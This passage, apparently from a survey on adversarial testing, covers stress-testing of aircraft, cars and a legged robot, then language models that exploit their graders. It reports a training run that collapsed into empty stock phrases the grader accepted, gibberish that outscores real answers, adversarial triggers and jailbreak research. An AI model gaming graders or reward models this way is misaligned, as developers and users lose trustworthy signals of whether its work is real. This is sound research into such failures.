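Gimitest also supports metamorphic testing, which is useful when nobody knows the right action. The tester changes a situation in a way that should have a predictable effect. For example, if gravity increases, a spacecraft should use more thrust to land. Wang and colleagues' comparison of Go boards with closed and broken rings works similarly.

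### Looking for likely failures

In driving, unlike in Go, a tester can nearly always force a failure. For example, another car can swerve into the agent's lane too late for any driver to avoid a crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to argue that testers should look for the most likely failure instead of any failure.

In adaptive stress testing, a learning algorithm controls the system's surroundings. At each time step it chooses a disturbance x, such as a gust of wind or a change in a pedestrian's speed. A probability model supplies p(x), the likelihood of that disturbance, and the simulator reports whether the system has failed, as *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) sets out. In its usual form, the total reward for a run is

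log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + ... + log p(x_T) − d.

Here d is zero if the system fails. Otherwise it is the miss distance, such as how close the car came to the pedestrian. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes this distance as a guide towards failures. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that end in failure, the most likely one scores highest.

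Suppose a car can hit a pedestrian in two ways. In the first, the pedestrian speeds up slightly at each of three steps, with probability 0.2 each time, so the total probability is 0.2³ = 0.008. In the second, the pedestrian walks normally for two steps, each with probability 0.5, and then leaps forward with probability 0.001, so the total is 0.00025. The rewards are the natural logs of these probabilities, about −4.8 and −8.3, so the search selects the gradual change of speed.

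The preference for likely events can also keep the search from finding any failure, because the algorithm may learn to choose only likely actions, as Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) warn in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*. If such a search finds nothing, the system may be safe, but the algorithm may also have been poorly trained, or its reward may have discouraged it from searching far enough.

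Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, to find the most likely ways for planes to come dangerously close to each other. They also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed but the older system, TCAS, did not. Like MADRID's comparison with weaker policies, this leaves out failures that the alternative could not have avoided either. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to self-driving cars.

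### Pushing over a four-legged robot

A tester can set limits on the size of each disturbance instead of using a probability model. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*. They began in simulation with a simple walking controller and an adversary that could push the robot's body with up to 100 newtons in each horizontal direction.

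The team first ran four standard tests, including steady pushes, sudden impacts and maximum pushes in random directions, under the same force limit as the learned adversary. None of these tests made the robot fall in 1,000 trials, while the adversary made it fall every time. Because the force limit was the same, the difference came from the timing and direction of the pushes.

People did little better than the standard tests. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with joysticks, and only three succeeded. Those three had average times ranging from 4 to 11.5 seconds. The adversary took 1.38 seconds, even though the researchers had limited how often it could change its pushes and hidden the robot's joint readings from it. Five minutes is a short time to learn a new task, so the experiment is better evidence about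 casual testing by experts than about what a determined person could do.

The researchers then attacked a much more robust controller, which had helped a team win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots in underground environments. The adversary could change the robot's speed commands, alter its estimate of its own tilt by up to 3 degrees and push its feet with up to 15 newtons of force. Real errors in the tilt estimate approach 3 degrees when the robot walks on flat ground indoors. Without constraints on smoothness, the adversary switched abruptly between extreme values, so the researchers penalised large weights in its network to make the disturbances smoother and more like real errors.

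The adversary toppled the robot in simulation and in reality using only false commands and errors in its tilt readings. It failed in both when the researchers limited the tilt error to 2 degrees. Unlike an adversarial policy, this attack edits the robot's input, but it is reasonable to test for false tilt readings because sensors do go wrong.

An adversary attacking the same controller could not topple the robot with any one type of disturbance, but it succeeded with any two. In a separate comparison on this controller, Shi and colleagues rewarded an adversary with the negative of the robot's own reward, and it never learned to cause a fall. The robot loses points for walking badly but scores zero once it has fallen, so the adversary earned more by keeping it upright but walking badly. A tester who had tried only this reward might have concluded that the robot was safe.

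Shi and colleagues also checked their method against a flaw they had created by training a controller without any pushes from the side. The adversary learned to push this controller over from the left. After they retrained the controller against that attack, a new adversary pushed it over from the right. Because the method found these weaknesses, its failure to find one in another test is more credible. In that test, they retrained the DARPA controller with the adversary present in 5% of cases, and new adversaries failed to topple it even with tilt errors of up to 5 degrees. This does not prove the controller is safe, since some of the Go networks also looked robust until a better-trained adversary beat them.

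### Accidents and deliberate attacks

Shi and colleagues conclude that the risk of meeting such failures in normal operation is not negligible, but their evidence is fairly weak. Although each disturbance was a realistic size, the adversary combined them at the worst possible moments, and it is much harder to ensure that a whole sequence is realistic than that each disturbance is. The study did not estimate how often such a sequence would occur by chance.

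Uesato and colleagues' method can provide such an estimate. It tests dangerous starting postures more often than they would normally occur, then corrects for this when calculating the risk. If the tester uses a posture 100 times as often as normal, each fall from it counts as a hundredth of a fall. This gives an unbiased estimate of the normal failure rate, usually with far fewer runs than random testing.

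That rate is what matters for accident risk. Suppose a car has one flaw that causes a crash once in 10,000 trips and another that causes a crash once in 10 billion. If the crashes are equally bad, the first flaw does a million times as much harm, so a developer should fix it first. Restricting the search to plausible behaviour then saves effort that would otherwise go into extremely rare events.

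Someone who wants to cause a crash can choose a rare flaw over a common one if the rare one is easier to trigger. For an attacker, what matters is whether they can trigger the flaw and how much effort that takes, not how often it arises by chance. Limiting tests to plausible behaviour would therefore hide the kind of exploit found in Go. If 50 of the cyclic adversary's moves were each ten times less likely than a normal player's, the whole sequence would have a probability 10^50 times lower under a model of normal play. Adaptive stress testing with such a model would steer away from the attack that beats KataGo.

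People can also become more likely to use an exploit once it is known. Hardly anyone would have tried to build a ring against a Go program before Wang and colleagues published their attack, but afterwards people learned to do it by hand. A probability model based on earlier games would then have been out of date.

Implausible failures also help researchers understand what an agent has learned. Few real opponents would lie down in front of a runner, but the blocker that did so led to the masking experiment, which showed why the runner falls. A search for likely failures would probably have missed this one.

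The right limits on the adversary therefore depend on what the agent will face. A collision avoidance system deals mostly with weather, faulty sensors and pilots who also want to avoid a crash, so most testing should target likely failures. A trading program faces people who profit from its mistakes, so its developers should let the adversary make any move a real trader could, however odd it looks.

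## Empty or nonsensical text that sways language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. For many questions, no simple rule can check the answer, so developers often have a second language model grade it. If the grader never changes, the model in training is in much the same position as an adversary facing a frozen victim.

### A training run that collapsed

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) first noticed the problem described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* when one of their training runs went wrong. They were training a 7-billion-parameter model on 30,000 questions, and a model ten times larger graded its answers. The grader received the question, a reference answer and the new answer, and output yes for a reward of 1 or no for a reward of 0.

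The answers soon shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. On 5,000 new questions, the trained model gave the same reply 94% of the time. This was a stock phrase that might introduce a solution, but no solution followed. The grader accepted about 90% of the model's replies.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows why training allows this. If the grader accepts every correct answer, the average reward is

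chance of a correct answer + chance of a wrong answer that the grader accepts.

Training increases the average reward, whether it comes from solving problems or from fooling the grader. Suppose one model solves 60% of the problems and never fools the grader, so its average reward is 0.6. Another model that solves none of them, but always answers with a phrase that the grader accepts 90% of the time, gets 0.9.

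During experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent learned to fill its actions with increasingly complex code-like text, which overwhelmed the grader. An extra style check stopped this.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that a more accurate grader can be easier to exploit. They trained a small language model to grade maths answers, which improved its results on a fixed set of answers. But a model trained on this grader's rewards began to exploit it, and its best average score on maths tests was 55.6%. The same model reached 57.3% with the original grader and showed no sign of exploiting it. As with game-playing agents, accuracy on ordinary examples was a poor guide to how well the grader would work against a model trained to maximise its rewards.

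### How often graders accept an empty answer

After the collapse, Zhao and colleagues tested graders on ten nearly empty replies, each either punctuation or a stock phrase. None contained an answer, so every acceptance was a mistake. The table gives average acceptance rates over five sets of questions, and the highest rate for any one reply on any one set.

| Grader | Average acceptance | Highest acceptance |
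|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (the grader in the collapsed run) | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B after training on 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B after the same training plus 20,000 solution openings | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Among the Qwen2.5 graders, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters best balanced accuracy and resistance to empty answers. The larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, accepted more empty answers. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large grader solves the problem itself, then compares the reference answer with its own solution instead of the submitted answer.

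To test this, they removed the question from the grader's input. On a set of school maths problems, the 72-billion-parameter model's acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero. Similarly, the masked runner beat the adversary once it could no longer see its opponent. On a set of general reasoning questions, however, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Without the question, the grader has nothing to solve, so the suspected habit can't explain the remaining errors.

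More search made KataGo harder to beat, but extra reasoning can make a grader either harder or much easier to fool. Zhao and colleagues had graders reason step by step and took a majority vote over five attempts. This cut the 72-billion-parameter model's acceptance rate from 51.4% to 5.3% on one set of general questions, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's rate from 12.8% to 87.6% on the school maths problems.

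### Retraining the grader

The last row of the table shows how well Zhao and colleagues' repair worked. They had another model write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it as a wrong answer. None of the ten test replies appeared among these examples. The retrained grader almost never accepted an empty answer, and it agreed with human graders about as well as the version without the extra examples. Ordinary training in grading had already cut the average from 12.6% to 1.1%, which was most of the improvement. The added examples helped most with the replies that still got through.

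The researchers chose the ten replies in advance, so this test is like playing an old Go adversary against a retrained KataGo. A newly trained attacker is a harder test of the defence. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained one in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. A reward model gives an answer a numerical score, usually an estimate of how much people would like it. The attacker was a language model that learned to write answers that the target reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored poorly.

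Bukharin and colleagues' attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against leading reward models, some of which gave high scores to answers with no punctuation or with random text in the middle. They then added about 1,000 of the attacker's answers to the training data as examples of bad answers, trained a new reward model and attacked again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Language models could also train on the new reward model's scores for three times as many steps without starting to exploit it.

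This is a better outcome than Tseng and colleagues got from nine rounds in Go. But it shows only that one method of attack, which searched only for readable text, had stopped working.

### Gibberish that outscores a good answer

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) extended the search to unreadable text. Their experiment is the closest parallel to the robot games, because they trained attackers by reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model and gave them only its scores. The reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. For comparison, the team scored answers written by GPT-5 and sequences of random tokens.

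| Text | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | Not applicable |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% |
| Trained attacker based on Qwen3 | 33.6 | 97.6% |
| Trained attacker based on Llama 3.1 | 43.8 | 100% |

The attackers' texts mix scraps of several languages with repeated bits of code, and plainly do not answer the question. Random tokens are just as unreadable, but the reward model gives them low scores, so strangeness alone does not earn a high score. Before training, the Llama-based attacker outscored GPT-5 only about 1% of the time. Attacks on a second reward model succeeded 93% to 98% of the time, compared with 1% for random tokens.

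The effect can also depend on a long stretch of text. When Zhang and colleagues cut the Qwen-based attacker's texts to 1,792 tokens, the texts scored about 7 on average, well below GPT-5's answers. Restoring the last 256 tokens raised the average above 30.

### Which flaw a model finds first

These attackers had the sole aim of fooling a grader. A model in ordinary training finds a flaw only if it happens to produce the right kind of answer. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore tried to predict the first flaw a model would exploit from

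exposure = N · p · a,

where N is the number of answers per training step, p is the share of answers that show a given pattern, such as a lone symbol, and a is the share of those that the grader wrongly accepts. Suppose a model writes 256 answers per step. A pattern that appears in 4% of them and fools the grader half the time earns about 5.1 rewards per step. One that appears in 0.3% and fools the grader 90% of the time earns only 0.7, so the model should exploit the more common pattern first.

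The prediction worked well in experiments with a small model. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12. The pattern that the grader accepted most often came first in only six of those runs.

Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns in the model's earlier training, because it almost never produced them on its own. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model matched any of the 14 patterns, and in control runs without planted patterns, the model exploited none of them within 300 steps. Timbers and colleagues' chess adversary probably failed for a similar reason. The collapsed model in Zhao and colleagues' run may have found its phrase more easily, because the phrase is a natural way to begin a real solution.

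Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares each answer with others to the same problem, so an accepted empty answer stands out when most honest attempts fail. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to block the pattern that the model had previously exploited first. The model exploited another pattern instead, and the rule delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

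### Where the comparison with games breaks down

A grader stays fixed, like a victim, but it makes a single judgement instead of playing a game against an opponent, so non-transitivity doesn't arise.

The goalie that wriggles on the floor wins under the rules of its game, but an empty answer doesn't solve the problem even if the grader accepts it. A person with the reference answer can see that the grader is wrong, so the error is easier to establish than a flaw in a Go program, which may take a strong player to recognise.

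The two kinds of exploit also differ in whom they harm. A game adversary is supposed to beat its victim. The developers of the collapsed model, who also controlled the grader, wanted the model to solve problems, and the exploit ruined it instead. Zhang et al. and Bukharin et al. trained their attackers to fool the grader, so those attackers are closer to game adversaries.

The empty replies are also less specific than a trained adversary's behaviour. The same ten replies fool graders from several companies, and a person could find them by trying a few obvious candidates. This makes them more like the hand-written Edge strategy in Go than the cyclic attack. The gibberish is closer to the trained blocker's behaviour, because it took optimisation to find and random text does not work in its place.

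### Can unreadable text carry meaning?

The gibberish raises a reward model's score even though it contains nothing about the question. Other unreadable text does pass information to a language model. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) shuffled the words of ordinary passages and inserted stray symbols. A search program then replaced pieces of the text one at a time, keeping the changes that made two small language models most likely to reconstruct the original.

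The team then asked models plain-English questions about the results. One set of 100 passages described invented companies and people, so that models couldn't answer from memory. Another set contained 100 fairly easy maths problems. The table shows the average accuracy of five models, including GPT-4o, that were not used in the search.

| Text given to the model | Invented facts | Maths problems |
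|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with stray symbols | 54% | 27% |
| Unreadable text after the search | 80% | 54% |

The search started from the shuffled text, so it accounts for a gain of about 26 percentage points in each set. Its results also worked on models other than the two used in the search, which suggests that it did not just exploit a quirk of those two. But much of the effect comes from words that survive from the original, since models could answer over half of the factual questions from shuffled text alone. When Duan and colleagues tried to exclude the original words, the results were much worse.

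Another control kept the 70% of tokens that most influenced a model and mixed in random ones. Four models scored between 16% and 28% on these maths problems, compared with 41% to 75% on the searched text. This comparison is less fair than the one with shuffled words. In the paper's example, the shortened problem lacks a number needed for the answer, while the searched text still contains it.

Duan and colleagues also trained models on 1,000 instructions in unreadable form, paired with normal answers. In head-to-head comparisons, these models won 47% to 52% of the time against models trained on readable instructions. The controls replaced the instructions with random tokens or left them out:

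| Instructions used in training | Llama 3 70B's average on a broad test | Gemma 2 9B's average on the same test |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | 76.0% | 60.5% |
| Unreadable, after the search | 74.8% | 60.5% |
| None | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Random tokens | 62.7% | 52.6% |

The larger model did far better with the unreadable instructions than with random ones or none. The smaller model did nearly as well with no instructions, so it must have learned mostly from the answers.

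Tokens from the original passage generally had the most influence inside the models. The models' internal representation of the unreadable text also moved much closer to that of the original once they received the question. The models seem to pick out familiar words and use the question to work out how they fit together. The text clearly carries some information for the models, though calling it a language overstates this.

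Nonsensical text can also reveal a shortcut that a model has learned. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues searched for short phrases that change a model's output when added to almost any input. Three unrelated words cut one model's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86% to 29%. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a single added word could reduce accuracy from about 90% to under 1%. The effective words in that test matched known biases in the training data and also fooled a model not used in the search.

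### Graders and safeguards in 2026

Newer graders still vary widely in how easily meaningless text sways them. Lyu and colleagues tested two Qwen models released in 2026 by submitting 14 such patterns as answers to 471 maths problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone symbol as the correct answer to 84.7% of the problems, though it rejected nearly everything else. Qwen3.8-27B accepted none of the patterns on more than 1.5% of problems.

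Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, found that fixed ways of disguising the text of harmful requests almost never worked, while attempts that adapted to a model's replies did better.
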